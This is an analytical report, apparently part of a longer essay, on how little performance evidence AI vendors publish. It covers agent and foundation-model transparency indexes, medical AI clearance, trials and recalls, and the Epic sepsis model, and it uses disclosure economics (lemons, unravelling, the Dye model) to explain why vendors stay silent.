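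Staufer and colleagues covered only thirty products, chosen for their prominence. They also left out specialised products, such as agents for legal analysis, so the counts can't be generalised to the tools a law firm or school might buy.

### Where the model maker's documents stop

Most of the 30 agents run on models from the GPT, Claude or Gemini families, whose makers publish long documents about the models. Vendors can borrow these documents just as they borrow benchmark scores. Staufer and colleagues did not count the documents as tests of the agents, and they warn that documentation covering only the model may falsely reassure buyers and regulators.

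HubSpot's Breeze shows why a model developer's documentation isn't enough to evaluate an agent. Breeze runs on OpenAI's models and selects one automatically. HubSpot supplies the templates and the connections to a company's databases. The customer fills in the templates, decides which actions need approval, and can set the agent to start by itself whenever a record changes. OpenAI could document its model flawlessly without covering any of this, because its staff don't know what HubSpot's templates contain or what a customer has typed into them. HubSpot can't inspect everything its customers build either. The buyer would need a test of the finished arrangement, but only four products in the AI Agent Index had even a system card (a longer document similar to a model card) that covered the agent as well as the model: ChatGPT Agent, Codex, Claude Code and Google's Gemini 2.5 Computer Use. According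 to the index's *Further Details*, a companion page to the paper, developers disclosed a safety evaluation of the agent itself for only four of the 13 agents that worked at the highest levels of independence.

The model makers' own documents also leave out information. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 yes-or-no questions about what they disclose. A foundation model is a large general-purpose model on which other companies build products. The index used each company's flagship model as of May 2025, so the scores describe documents that are well over a year old.

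| Disclosure about the flagship model | Capabilities | Risks |
|---|---|---|
| Company published an evaluation when it released the model | 12 of 13 | 4 of 13 |
| Company published the code and prompts needed to repeat it | 2 of 13 | 1 of 13 |

Model makers nearly always publish performance results, unlike the vendors in the GovAI registry. But outsiders could repeat the capability tests of only two, AI21 Labs and IBM. None of the 13 reported how much of the test material was also in the model's training data. Without that figure, a reader can't tell how much of a high score comes from memorization rather than ability.

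Wan and colleagues also found that model cards and technical reports generally leave out essential facts about the model. Six companies, including Google and OpenAI, got no points for basic information such as their models' size and design.

The average score fell from 58 in 2024 to about 41 in 2025, partly because some companies stopped disclosing things they had disclosed before. But the drop is a poor measure of how much more secretive the industry became, because 55 of the 100 questions were new in 2025, only nine were unchanged, and the researchers had deliberately made several stricter. Participation rates are easier to compare. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), the project's summary page, reports that 30 percent of the companies the team contacted agreed to submit a report, down from 74 percent in 2024.

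### Asking again

Companies often disclose more when researchers follow up. Wan and colleagues sent each of the 13 companies its draft scores and invited a reply. On average, the companies clarified or corrected their answers to 19 of the 100 questions, and the average score rose by nearly 10 points, mostly because of these changes. AI21 Labs gained 19 points. Staufer and colleagues sent the agent makers their draft entries on 12 December 2025 with a deadline of 11 January, but received substantive comments on only four of the 30 products, probably in part because of the holidays.

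Some results may also reach buyers without becoming public. A vendor can show a city its test report under a confidentiality agreement, and neither the FactSheet study nor the two indexes would count it. The counts therefore show how little an outsider can find, and a determined customer may know more. How often vendors share results this way is unknown, but the practice doesn't help researchers or smaller buyers.

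Kuehnert and colleagues consider the FactSheet a poor test of quality but a reasonably good way to start a conversation, and they don't accuse vendors of bad faith. One vendor, asked about the conditions in which its product does poorly, replied that outcomes "totally depend on the use case". This is worthless as a disclosure, but an official can respond by describing the city's use and asking for results on that. Another vendor wrote that it managed bias through "a mandatory human review process". The official can ask who the reviewers are, how many outputs they see, and how often they overrule the system.

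This view rests partly on interviews with people who had already chosen to work with the coalition, and the researchers volunteered there during the study, so they may have seen the form at its most useful. A conversation also depends on the official knowing what to ask next. The researchers still recommend that the coalition not certify products based on FactSheets alone, and that governments combine the forms with independent audits, trial runs and the experience of other cities that have bought the same product.

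## How much evidence is published for AI medical products

Researchers can count published evidence more reliably for medical AI than for city software or AI agents. Companies must satisfy a regulator before selling most medical AI, so researchers can take a long list of products and look for evidence on each one, instead of studying only the vendors that filled in a form. The US regulator, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), publishes its list. Europe had no official equivalent, so researchers in the Netherlands compiled one for radiology, the specialty with by far the most AI products.

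### What clearance and the CE mark establish

The usual American route to market for a medical device is 510(k) clearance. The maker has to show that its product is "substantially equivalent" to a predicate, a device already legally on sale. Low- or moderate-risk products with no predicate go through De Novo review. High-risk products need premarket approval, the strictest route, which requires clinical evidence of safety and effectiveness. *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* (Lin, Jain and colleagues, 2025) examined the 691 AI devices that the FDA had allowed onto the market by July 2023. Of these, 668 came through 510(k), 20 through De Novo and 3 through premarket approval.

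Suppose a company has written a program that marks possible lung nodules on chest scans. To get 510(k) clearance, the company might submit tests in which the program does about as well as an older nodule-marking program. It wouldn't have to run a study of whether doctors catch more cancers with the program or whether patients live longer. If the older program was cleared by comparison with a still older one, there may be no such study for any of the three.

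The predicate does not have to use AI. The AI devices cleared in 2024 had 141 different predicates, 50 of which were not on the FDA's list of AI devices (Almarie, Gonzalez-Gonzalez and colleagues, 2025, *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration*). A predicate can also be a product that its maker has recalled (Windecker, Baj and colleagues, 2025, *Generalizability of FDA-Approved AI-Enabled Medical Devices for Clinical Use*).

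Clearance still involves some testing, and a hospital can take it as a sign that the FDA found the product comparable to something already in use, but it doesn't establish a benefit. Sebastián Cajas Ordóñez, who co-wrote the largest count of American devices, said in AuntMinnie's *Most FDA-cleared AI medical devices not tested on patient outcomes* that clearance means equivalence, "not that using it makes patients better off".

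In Europe, a medical product needs a CE mark, which certifies that it meets European Union rules. The product's risk class determines how much checking the mark requires. For class I, the lowest, the maker certifies its own product. From class IIa upwards, an outside auditor, called a notified body, has to examine the file, including the results of validation (tests of whether the product does its job). Van Leeuwen, Schalekamp and colleagues (2021), in *Artificial intelligence in radiology*, found 32 class I and 53 class IIa products among 100 on sale in 2020, and could not determine the class of the other 15. Some products that did much the same job were in different classes. The researchers expected the Medical Device Regulation, which replaced the older rules in May 2021, to move most imaging software into class IIa or IIb.

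The new regulation also requires makers to supply clinical evidence and to monitor their products after sale. But hospitals can't read that evidence, because the file is confidential, and Ward notes in *Dutch team pinpoints key trends in radiology AI* that makers don't have to publish the results of their monitoring. For *A trustworthy AI reality-check*, Fehr, Citro and colleagues (2024) searched the EU's device database, EUDAMED, in January 2023 for 14 radiology products in class IIb. Only four had an entry, and none of the entries described how the maker had designed or tested the product.

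Regulators therefore see data that buyers don't, and a product with no published study may have passed a serious review. This limits what anyone can conclude from the counts below. But a review based on unpublished data doesn't much help a hospital that wants to know which of two cleared products makes fewer mistakes, or whether either will work on its own patients.

### Published studies in Europe

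Van Leeuwen and colleagues searched the medical database PubMed for the name of every product and vendor on their list, checked the vendors' websites, and asked the vendors for papers. A product counted as having evidence if at least one peer-reviewed paper reported how well it worked on data not used to train it. Thirty-six of the 100 products met this standard, with a total of 237 papers.

Antonissen, Tryfonos and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial intelligence in radiology*, repeated the analysis for products on sale in March 2023. By then the list had grown to 173 products, 66 percent of which had at least one paper. Both teams graded the papers on a six-level scale. The lowest two levels cover technical feasibility and diagnostic accuracy, such as the software's sensitivity when it works alone. Level 3 covers whether radiologists do better with the software than without it, and the top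 three concern treatment, patients' health, and costs to society. The table sorts products by the highest level any of their papers reached.

| Best published evidence | All 100 products, 2020 | All 173 products, 2023 | The 85 products on both lists, 2020 | The same 85, 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 64% | 34% | 61% | 19% |
| Feasibility or accuracy (levels 1–2) | 18% | 35% | 19% | 39% |
| Effect on diagnosis, treatment, patients or costs (levels 3–6) | 18% | 31% | 20% | 43% |

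This is a big improvement in three years, and the 36 percent figure is now well out of date. The improvement came mostly from researchers publishing studies of products that previously had none. The removal of products without evidence explains little of it, since the 85 products that remained had only a slightly higher share with evidence in 2020 than the full list did (39 percent against 36). New products still tend to arrive with little published evidence. The percentages imply that about half of them, roughly 45 of 88, had a paper by 2023.

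The 66 percent figure is less reassuring than it looks. A product counts as having evidence if it has a single paper, even one that found that it performed badly. The count also includes papers published since 2015, and the early ones may describe versions that vendors replaced long ago. Level 3 includes experiments in which radiologists read stored scans with and without the software, which are useful but fall short of showing that patients benefit.

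The number of studies changed more than the studies themselves. Among the 421 papers new to the second review, 57 percent measured diagnostic accuracy and 24 percent reached level 3 or above. The share of studies independent of the vendor fell from 49 to 45 percent, and the share that were prospective (planned before the data were collected) fell from 19 to 16 percent. Either drop could be due to chance. The clearest gain was in the share of studies with data from more than one hospital or centre, which rose from 30 to 41 percent.

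Even the second count is more than three years old, so today's share is unknown. Antonissen and colleagues mention two large studies of AI in breast screening, MASAI and PRAIM, that came out after their cutoff and provide the kind of real-world evidence they had found scarce. They add that such evidence was still largely confined to breast imaging.

Fehr and colleagues checked the public documents for their 14 products against 55 questions about topics such as training data, test results and known limits, giving up to one point for each answer. The products scored between 6.4 and 60.9 percent, with a median of 29.1 percent. Performance results were public for 10 of the 14, but only five had any information about fairness across demographic groups. The scores probably understate what a persistent reader could find, because the researchers spent at most ten minutes on each vendor's website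 and left out papers without a company co-author, which would include the most independent ones.

### Public summaries in the United States and Japan

The FDA publishes a summary of the evidence behind most of its decisions, so researchers can count how often these summaries include the information a buyer would look for. Lin and colleagues read the summaries for their 691 devices and found that 46.7 percent did not include the study design and 53.3 percent did not include the sample size. Only 24 percent included the device's sensitivity and 22 percent its specificity. Only 6.2 percent included precision (which doctors call positive predictive value), although a radiologist would use it to estimate how many of the alarms will be real.

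Some of those gaps are harmless. Sensitivity does not apply to software that sharpens an image or measures the volume of a brain region, and the FDA's list includes whole scanners with an AI feature. So some of the 76 percent of summaries without a sensitivity figure had none to include. A missing study design is harder to excuse, since every test has a design.

Windecker and colleagues reviewed the summaries for 903 devices, up to August 2024. The summaries described a clinical performance study for 505 devices (56 percent), stated that there had been none for 218 (24 percent), and did not say either way for 180 (20 percent). For 259 of the 505, the summary did not give the study's design. Another 193 studies were retrospective, meaning that researchers ran the device on existing records, 41 were prospective without randomisation, and 12 were randomised trials.

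Newer summaries include a little more data. Almarie and colleagues found that summaries for the 168 devices the FDA authorised in 2024 reported sensitivity for 32 percent of the devices and both sensitivity and specificity for 29 percent. They gave the race or ethnicity of the test patients for 15.5 percent.

In Japan, by contrast, performance figures are normal. Kikuchi, Walston and colleagues read the package inserts (the official product leaflets) of all 20 AI radiology products that the national regulator had approved by the end of 2024 for *Scoping review of regulatory transparency in AI-based radiology software* (2026). Eighteen of the inserts include a sensitivity figure. Of the other two, one gives a rate of agreement with a reference standard, and the other states only that the product met its 70 percent target. Twelve products had also been tested with doctors reading images with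 and without the software, and in all twelve cases the doctors did significantly better with it.

The inserts contain much less information about the patients. None had full information on age, sex and nationality or ethnicity, and 16 gave only the number of cases. The tests also differed considerably between products, which makes the figures hard to compare. One breast ultrasound program has a sensitivity of 100 percent per case and a specificity of 2.2 percent. The sensitivity alone would mislead a buyer, because the program also raised an alarm on nearly every healthy case.

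Another breast ultrasound program reached 100 percent sensitivity, 73.0 percent specificity and 80.0 percent accuracy on 50 images. The insert doesn't give the number of positive images, but the other figures are only consistent with 13 positives, all caught, and 37 negatives, 27 of them correctly identified. The 95 percent Wilson interval for sensitivity therefore runs from about 77 to 100 percent. Even this short disclosure lets readers work out that the perfect score is based on 13 images, which they couldn't do if the vendor had advertised only the 100 percent.

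None of these counts compares rival products on the same cases, as Project AIR does for some radiology software.

### Trials and patient outcomes

*1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes* (Abulibdeh, Cajas Ordóñez and colleagues, 2026) reports a search of the public registry ClinicalTrials.gov for trials of every AI device that the FDA had authorised by 5 December 2025. The search linked 34 devices (2.5 percent) to a trial. Twelve had results in the registry and 12 had a peer-reviewed publication. In three of the 34 trials, the main outcome was one that patients would notice, such as death, serious illness or quality of life. Most of the others measured diagnostic accuracy or a similar stand-in for patient outcomes.

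The title is stronger than the method can support. Abulibdeh and colleagues found the trials by following links in the FDA's summary pages, so they would have missed any trial not linked there, including one that began after clearance. They acknowledge that they could not open every summary in full and did not systematically look for unregistered studies. Windecker and colleagues examined a shorter list of devices and found 53 whose summaries described a prospective study or randomised trial. Abulibdeh and colleagues found only 34 registered trials, and their table lists four of those as retrospective. The true rate of prospective testing is therefore probably above 2.5 percent, though still low. The figure of three may likewise be an undercount, since it comes from the same search.

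Some devices may not need such a trial. Van Leeuwen and colleagues argue that the right level of evidence depends on the product's purpose. If software takes a measurement that a radiologist would otherwise take by hand, showing that the measurement is accurate may be enough, and a long clinical study might mainly raise the price. This seems right for a program that calculates prostate volume. It is much less convincing for a program that picks out normal mammograms so that radiologists can spend less time on them, because the effect on patients depends on which cancers the program misses and how radiologists behave when they rely on it.

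Abulibdeh and colleagues did not sort the 1,357 devices by how independently they work or how closely a doctor supervises them. Their 0.2 percent is therefore a share of all devices, and the share could be much higher among devices that should have had an outcome trial. They also had no comparison group of devices without AI. Most of those are also cleared through 510(k), so the shortage of evidence may have more to do with how the US regulates devices than with AI.

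Their paper concedes that missing public evidence doesn't prove weak oversight, because the FDA does its own monitoring. The paper mistakenly lists MAUDE, the FDA's adverse-event database, among the non-public mechanisms. Other researchers download MAUDE reports and publish analyses of them.

### Recalls

Two teams have used recalls to check whether products without a reported validation study do worse after they reach hospitals. These products should do no worse if unpublished evidence is as good as published evidence.

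In *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (2025), Lee, Kramer and colleagues matched 950 AI devices to FDA recall records. Sixty devices (6.3 percent) accounted for 182 recalls, and 43 percent of the recalls came within a year of clearance. Devices with no reported validation had 2.8 times the odds of a recall (95 percent interval, 1.6 to 4.7). Devices from publicly traded companies had 5.9 times the odds.

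*Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Ren, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) examines the 903 devices that Windecker and colleagues had catalogued. The raw rates show the same pattern.

| Clinical performance study in the FDA summary | Devices | Recalled |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | 505 | 2.6% |
| No | 218 | 7.8% |
| Not stated | 180 | 7.2% |

Validation may prevent recalls, but hardware is an obvious alternative explanation. Makers had recalled 12.1 percent of the devices that combine software with a machine and only 2.1 percent of the pure software. Some of the recalls that Lin and colleagues list are for problems that no test of an algorithm would have caught: low battery life, a probe handle that may crack, and lubricating grease that leaves marks on head scans.

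Suppose, for example, that validation has no effect on recalls, and that makers recall 12 percent of machines and 2 percent of software products. If machines make up half of the unvalidated devices but only 15 percent of the validated ones, makers will recall 7 percent of the unvalidated devices and 3.5 percent of the validated ones. The unvalidated devices look twice as risky only because more of them are machines.

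Lee and colleagues adjusted for the type of company, year of clearance and medical specialty, but not for hardware. When Ren and colleagues adjusted for hardware, the link between missing evidence and recalls became much weaker. Devices whose summaries didn't say whether a study was done had 1.39 times the recall rate of devices with a study, but the interval (0.84 to 3.52) includes no difference. Devices that combined software with a machine had 4.45 times the recall rate of software-only devices (interval 1.92 to 10.66). Ren and colleagues still describe missing study information as raising the likelihood of recall because they counted an effect as present if they judged it at least 80 percent probable, a looser standard than most medical research uses.

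Ren and colleagues may also have adjusted for too much, because they controlled for the faults that users reported after sale. If poor validation leads to faults and faults lead to recalls, holding the faults constant hides part of the harm from poor validation. Lee and colleagues classed 109 of their 182 recalls as diagnostic or measurement errors, which better testing could plausibly catch.

Recalls are an imperfect measure of quality because somebody has to notice the fault first. A company with thousands of customers will hear about more problems than one with ten, which could explain part of the gap between listed and private companies. Lee and colleagues suggest that investor pressure for faster launches is another reason, but say this needs further study. I think the two papers are weak evidence either way, and a causal link is plausible but unproven.

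### The Epic sepsis model

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection, and early treatment saves lives. Epic Systems, a leading American supplier of electronic health records, sells hospitals a model that uses a patient's record to score their risk of sepsis from 0 to 100 every 15 minutes. Hundreds of hospitals adopted the first version after its release in 2018.

Epic reported an area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC) between 0.76 and 0.83 from three sites. AUROC is the chance that the model scores a randomly chosen patient with sepsis higher than a randomly chosen patient without it. Random guessing would give an AUROC of 0.5, and a perfect model would have an AUROC of 1.

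In 2021 researchers at the University of Michigan published a test of a sepsis model on 38,455 of their own hospital's cases. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* (Patel, Crusco and colleagues, 2026) gives the AUROC as 0.63. At the alert threshold used, sensitivity was 33 percent and specificity 83 percent. Out of every 1,000 patients, 66 had sepsis, and the model caught 22 of them and missed 44. It also raised about 159 false alarms, so only around 12 percent of its alarms were right.

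Epic's sepsis model also scored below the company's range at ten other sites. Patel and colleagues combined those results with Michigan's and got an average AUROC of 0.65. Other tests have varied more widely. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* cites outside results from 0.47, slightly worse than chance, to 0.83, the top of Epic's range.

*Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey et al., 2026) offers some reasons for the gap. The first version of the model used antibiotics as a warning sign, but doctors often order antibiotics because they already suspect an infection, so the model could get credit for detecting what a doctor had already noticed. The developers also tested the model against a non-clinical definition of sepsis, and its performance carried over poorly from one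 hospital to another. These problems could explain the gap even if Epic reported its own results accurately.

Epic's figures for its other prediction tools have held up unevenly. Patel and colleagues compared them with outside tests.

| Epic tool | AUROC reported by Epic | AUROC in outside tests | Outside studies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sepsis, version 1 | 0.76–0.83 | 0.65 | 3 |
| Deterioration on the ward | 0.80 | 0.79 | 7 |
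| Unplanned readmission | 0.73 | 0.70 | 5 |
| End-of-life care index | 0.89 | 0.76 | 3 |
| Missed appointments | 0.77 | 0.62 | 2 |
| Death in intensive care | 0.90 | 0.89 | 1 |

For two of the six tools, the vendor's number was about right. Part of the gap for the end-of-life index comes from the choice of patients. Two of its three outside studies covered only people with cancer, who are harder to tell apart because so many are seriously ill. The third covered 215,731 people aged 65 or older and found 0.82, closer to Epic's figure but still below it.

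Epic's most substantial reply to the criticism of its sepsis model was a second version, released in 2022. It uses a different statistical method, addresses the earlier concerns about design, and lets each hospital tune it on data from its own past patients. Epic put its AUROC at 0.83 to 0.86 across three sites. Wong and colleagues cite a February 2025 Microsoft Teams meeting with two Epic employees as their source for that range.

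They then tested the new version at four American health systems, on 227,091 hospital visits that took place after each system had switched it on. To compare the sites, they set each site's alert threshold so that the model caught 60 percent of sepsis cases.

| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Score that triggers an alert | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
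| Share of flagged patients who developed sepsis | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |
| Sepsis cases left out of the test | 30.1% | 15.4% | 9.8% | 20.0% |

This time the outside results roughly matched the vendor's, and beat them at two sites. The new version did better than the old one at every site. Among the cases it caught, the typical alert came between 1.4 and 7.1 hours before doctors showed any sign of suspecting sepsis, depending on the site.

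The 60 percent figure leaves out some patients, as the last row of the table shows. On Epic's advice, the researchers excluded those who met the criteria for sepsis within the first hour, before a blood count was available, because the model's scores at that stage had varied a lot in internal tests. At Michigan, these patients made up 30 percent of sepsis cases. The model caught 60 percent of the rest, or about 42 percent of all cases. A hospital that read "60 percent sensitivity" in a brochure would probably not guess that these patients had been left out.

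The false-alarm rate depends just as heavily on what the tester counts. The table counts each hospital visit once. If every 15-minute score counts separately, and an alert is correct only when sepsis follows within four hours, then only 2 to 4 percent of alerts are correct. At Michigan, staff would have to investigate 69 alerts to find one such case. Both ways of counting are legitimate and use the same data. Wong and colleagues recommend silencing repeat alerts for a period after the first, and testing the model locally before relying on it. The trigger scores support local testing, because Michigan would miss many of the patients its threshold of 14 catches if it used Emory's threshold of 37.

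The study measured how well the model predicts sepsis, so the better AUROC doesn't establish that fewer patients die. The improvement does make the 2021 result a poor guide to the current product. But the 2021 result still applies to many hospitals. According to Epic, more than 100 healthcare organisations were still running the first version in August 2025, while 95 organisations with 731 hospitals were running the second.

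## Why companies keep their results to themselves

A vendor with a good test result has an obvious reason to publish it, so buyers have reason to suspect a vendor that doesn't. In the early 1980s economists showed that, under certain conditions, this suspicion should lead nearly every seller to reveal what it knows, including sellers with mediocre results. That hasn't happened with AI products. More than half of the vendors in the GovAI study gave no performance results, even on a form that asked for them. The economists' conditions may help explain why, because each condition that fails in practice gives vendors room to stay silent.

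### Good products at average prices

*The Market for "Lemons"* (Akerlof, 1970) describes a market in which sellers know the quality of their goods and buyers don't. Its example is used cars, where a "lemon" is a bad car. Suppose quality is spread evenly from 0 to 2, an owner values a car at its quality, and a buyer values it at one and a half times its quality. Every car is worth more to a buyer than to its owner, so all of them should be sold.

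No cars sell. At a price of 1, only owners of cars with quality below 1 will sell. Those cars have an average quality of 0.5, which makes them worth 0.75 to a buyer, so nobody pays 1. At a price of 0.75, owners of the better cars in that group won't sell either, and the average quality falls to 0.375. At every price, the cars on offer are worth less to buyers than the price.

AI vendors can face a milder version of this problem. Suppose three vendors sell invoice tools that are 95, 80 and 60 percent accurate. Buyers know these three figures but not which vendor has which, and they pay in proportion to the accuracy they expect. If no vendor publishes its accuracy, buyers expect the average, 78.3 percent, from each tool. The best vendor is then paid as if its tool were nearly 17 points less accurate than it is, and has little reason to spend money on improving it.

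In Akerlof's model, car owners cannot prove that their cars are good. Lecture notes from MIT pair his result with a "full disclosure principle" for sellers who do have proof, and call the two "roughly inverses".

### How silence should unravel

*The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (Grossman, 1981) explains the principle with boxes of apples. A box holds between 0 and 100 apples, and the seller knows how many. The seller can say nothing or something vague, such as "at least six", but cannot lie, because the buyer can count the apples later. A buyer who hears "at least six" should conclude that the box holds exactly six, since a seller with seven would have said seven. By the same reasoning, if the seller says nothing, the buyer should conclude that the box is empty.

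The same reasoning works on the three invoice tools, if all three vendors have tested their products and can prove the results:

1. While everyone is silent, buyers expect 78.3 percent from each vendor.
2. The vendor at 95 publishes and gains 16.7 points. Buyers now know that the two silent vendors are at 80 and 60, so they expect 70 from each.
3. The vendor at 80, whom buyers now take for a 70, publishes as well.
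4. One silent vendor remains, and buyers know that it is at 60. It may as well publish too.

Economists call this process unravelling. It requires only a ban on lying and buyers who assume the worst about companies that don't publish their results, so no law has to compel disclosure.

Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, reached the same result for a salesman who holds several pieces of data and can reveal or conceal each one. He noted that the buyer must in effect be able to verify the statement "I have reported everything I know", which someone buying an AI product can't do. Grossman restricted the argument to claims that are easy to communicate and check. A doctor who says "I am the best ulcer doctor in the world" has given a patient nothing to verify, and the vendor who promised "high accuracy" on a GovAI form did much the same.

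### Vendors that have never run a test

The apple seller knows how many apples are in the box, and the buyer knows that the seller knows. Many AI vendors, by contrast, may never have measured their product's accuracy. A vendor that hasn't tested its product has no result to publish, however good the product is, and can't easily prove that it isn't hiding one.

Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, tried to explain why managers withhold information, such as earnings forecasts, that would move the share price if released but wouldn't affect future earnings. One of his explanations was that investors can't tell a manager with bad news from a manager with no news. Smith, in *Disclosure and Financial Markets Lecture 8*, gives the general equation and its proof, and the equation can be applied to AI vendors with a little algebra.

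Suppose 1,000 vendors sell products whose quality is spread evenly from 0 to 100. A random half of them have tested their product and know its exact quality. Buyers know all this, but they don't know which vendors have tested. They pay a price equal to the quality they expect, and vendors can't lie.

Let T be the score at which a tested vendor does equally well by publishing and by staying silent. Vendors with higher scores publish. The silent group then contains the 500 untested vendors, whose quality averages 50, and the 5T tested vendors who scored below T, whose quality averages T/2. The average for the whole silent group is

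(500 × 50 + 5T × T/2) / (500 + 5T).

This average is what buyers will pay a silent vendor. A vendor with a score of exactly T is indifferent, so the average must equal T. Multiplying out and collecting terms gives

T² + 200T − 10,000 = 0,

and the positive solution is T = 100 × (√2 − 1), or about 41.4.

Of the 1,000 vendors, 293 publish their results, 207 withhold them, and 500 are untested. Buyers can't tell the vendors withholding a result from the untested ones. A vendor that scored 30 therefore gains about 11 points by staying silent, while the untested vendors lose almost 9 points each on average.

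If u is the share of vendors that have not tested, the same steps give T = 100√u / (1 + √u). The threshold falls as testing becomes more common.

| Vendors that have tested | Tested vendors stay silent below | Silent vendors, as a share of all | Silent vendors that are hiding a result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 48.7 | 95% | 5% |
| 50% | 41.4 | 71% | 29% |
| 75% | 33.3 | 50% | 50% |
| 90% | 24.0 | 32% | 68% |
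| 99% | 9.1 | 10% | 90% |

A vendor's silence therefore becomes stronger evidence of a poor score as a market matures and more vendors test their products. If only a tenth have tested, a buyer can infer very little from silence. If nearly all have, a silent vendor is probably hiding a very poor score. Nobody knows what share of AI vendors have tested their products, either in the whole market or in any part of it.

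Even in the 50 percent row, a vendor's silence is weak evidence of its product's quality. About 250 of the 707 silent vendors have an untested product of above-average quality, and a buyer who excluded every silent vendor would miss all of these products.

The threshold also depends on what buyers can find out. Dye found in *Investor Sophistication and Voluntary Disclosures* that it falls steadily as investors become more likely to know whether a firm has received information. This gives buyers of AI products a reason to ask "Have you tested this version?" before asking for the score. A vendor can avoid a request for results by writing about its values instead, but a question that calls for a written yes or no is harder to avoid. If the vendor answers yes, it can no longer let buyers assume it hasn't tested.

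The arithmetic leaves out a company's choice of whether to test. A company that expects a bad score can skip the test and truthfully say it has no results, and some products may be untested for that reason.

Theorists disagree about how reliably buyers' uncertainty prevents unravelling. *Disclosure Games with Large Evidence Spaces* (2019) describes the usual finding, that unravelling fails when buyers are unsure how much evidence a seller has and the seller can't prove a lack of it. *Random Disclosure Costs* (2026) argues that full unravelling can still occur in such models, even with disclosure costs, as long as the cost never exceeds the value implied by the worst result. In that outcome, no seller withholds results strategically, and uninformed sellers get no surplus. The paper accepts that outcomes with partial disclosure may also exist, and these look much more like the market that buyers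 of AI products face.

### When a published number has a cost

Unravelling can also stop because publishing is expensive. Smith also covers this case, using models that Jovanovic published in 1982 and Verrecchia in 1983. Suppose now that every vendor has tested, and that publishing costs a vendor the equivalent of 10 points of quality. If vendors below a quality threshold T stay silent, their average quality is T/2. A vendor at the threshold does equally well by publishing or staying silent, so T − 10 = T/2, and T is 20. Doubling the cost doubles the threshold, and at a cost of 50 points nobody publishes.

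The silent vendors in this example are still the ones with the worst results. They may face a real cost of disclosure, but it would not keep them quiet if their results were better. Vendors with good products stay silent when their disclosure costs are unusually high, so it matters what those costs are.

The best direct evidence about AI vendors comes from interviews that Kuehnert and colleagues conducted alongside their count of FactSheets. They spoke to nine people who worked for vendors and ten public officials, for 60 to 90 minutes each. The vendors ranged from a one-person company to firms with up to 200 staff. The interviewees from vendors talked mainly about legal and competitive risk, and about depending on models that other companies had built.

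Legal risk is one reason to withhold results. A customer can hold a vendor to "95 percent accurate" but not to "thoughtful design", and consumer protection law penalises false claims. Lawyers have already quoted a legal research company's accuracy promises to judges when explaining false citations. Kuehnert and colleagues found that legal worries weighed most on small firms without compliance staff. But the risk comes mostly from publishing a score alone. A vendor that also publishes the test conditions and error rate promises much less, so legal caution is a better argument for careful disclosure than for none.

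The vendors worried about rivals partly because public records laws let anyone request documents that a government holds. One said that "everything's FOIAed" (requested under the US Freedom of Information Act) and that an answer "could get right into your competitor's hands". Another, from a company that analyses survey data, would not want to write down "our methods... that's our edge". The vendors wanted to keep secret the instructions they give the model, their internal rules of thumb, and how they had fine-tuned it.

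Fear of copying is a good explanation for thin answers about how a product works but a poor one for the missing results, because test scores are not among those secrets. A transcription company can publish its word error rate on 500 council meetings without revealing any of its instructions to the model. A rival might learn a little from seeing which kinds of cases a vendor tests on, but the vendor could describe them vaguely and still disclose far more than most forms contained.

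Disclosure theory predicts that competition makes firms secretive only in some cases. According to Smith, it depends on whether good news for the firm is good or bad for its rivals. If a vendor's high score comes from better engineering, the news is bad for rivals and the vendor has two reasons to publish. If the score shows that AI can now do a job everyone thought was too hard for it, publishing may attract new competitors, so the vendor may prefer to stay quiet. Most performance claims seem to fit the first case, since vendors advertise them to win customers from each other.

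The vendors had mixed views about sharing results. The one who worried about public records also said that sharing more had led to better opportunities with state and local governments. Most of the vendors supported more rigorous evaluation and saw it as a way to stand out, roughly as Grossman would have predicted.

Dependence on other companies' models is also only a partial excuse. Many vendors build on a model such as GPT-4 and can't see its training data or internals. They described themselves as unable, rather than unwilling, to disclose this information. That fully explains why they can't answer questions about training data, but they could still run their own finished product on 500 cases and count the errors. If the cases came from a public test set, however, a vendor couldn't be sure that the model hadn't been trained on them.

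A vendor that withheld a result because it was embarrassing would be unlikely to tell a researcher so. Although the interviews are good evidence that these worries exist, they are weak evidence of how much the worries keep companies from publishing results.

### Data, grading, cost and updates

Vendors could give other reasons that are plausible but have less direct evidence behind them.

**Confidential customer data.** The most realistic test of a tool that detects invoice fraud uses customers' real invoices, which the vendor may have no right to release. The vendor can usually still release totals, such as how many invoices were tested, how many were fraudulent, and how many fraudulent and legitimate invoices the tool flagged. Confidentiality therefore explains why outsiders can't rerun the test, but it explains missing totals only if the customer's contract forbids releasing those too.

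Some tasks have no agreed right answer. Two competent clerks may disagree about which of two summaries of a council meeting is better, so a vendor could reasonably fear that critics will attack any definition of a good summary it picks. The vendor could still have clerks grade a sample and publish both the grades and how often the clerks agreed. The lack of an agreed answer is a serious reason for not publishing results for drafting and summarising tools, but it doesn't apply to transcription, where word error rate is the standard metric.

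**The cost of testing.** Expert labels can be very expensive, and labeling the 510 contracts cost an estimated $2 million. Other tests are cheap. If two clerks each grade 600 chatbot answers at three minutes per answer, the work takes 60 hours in total. A five-person company that sells a contract-review tool may be unable to afford a good test, but a 200-person company that sells a city chatbot would have trouble claiming the same.

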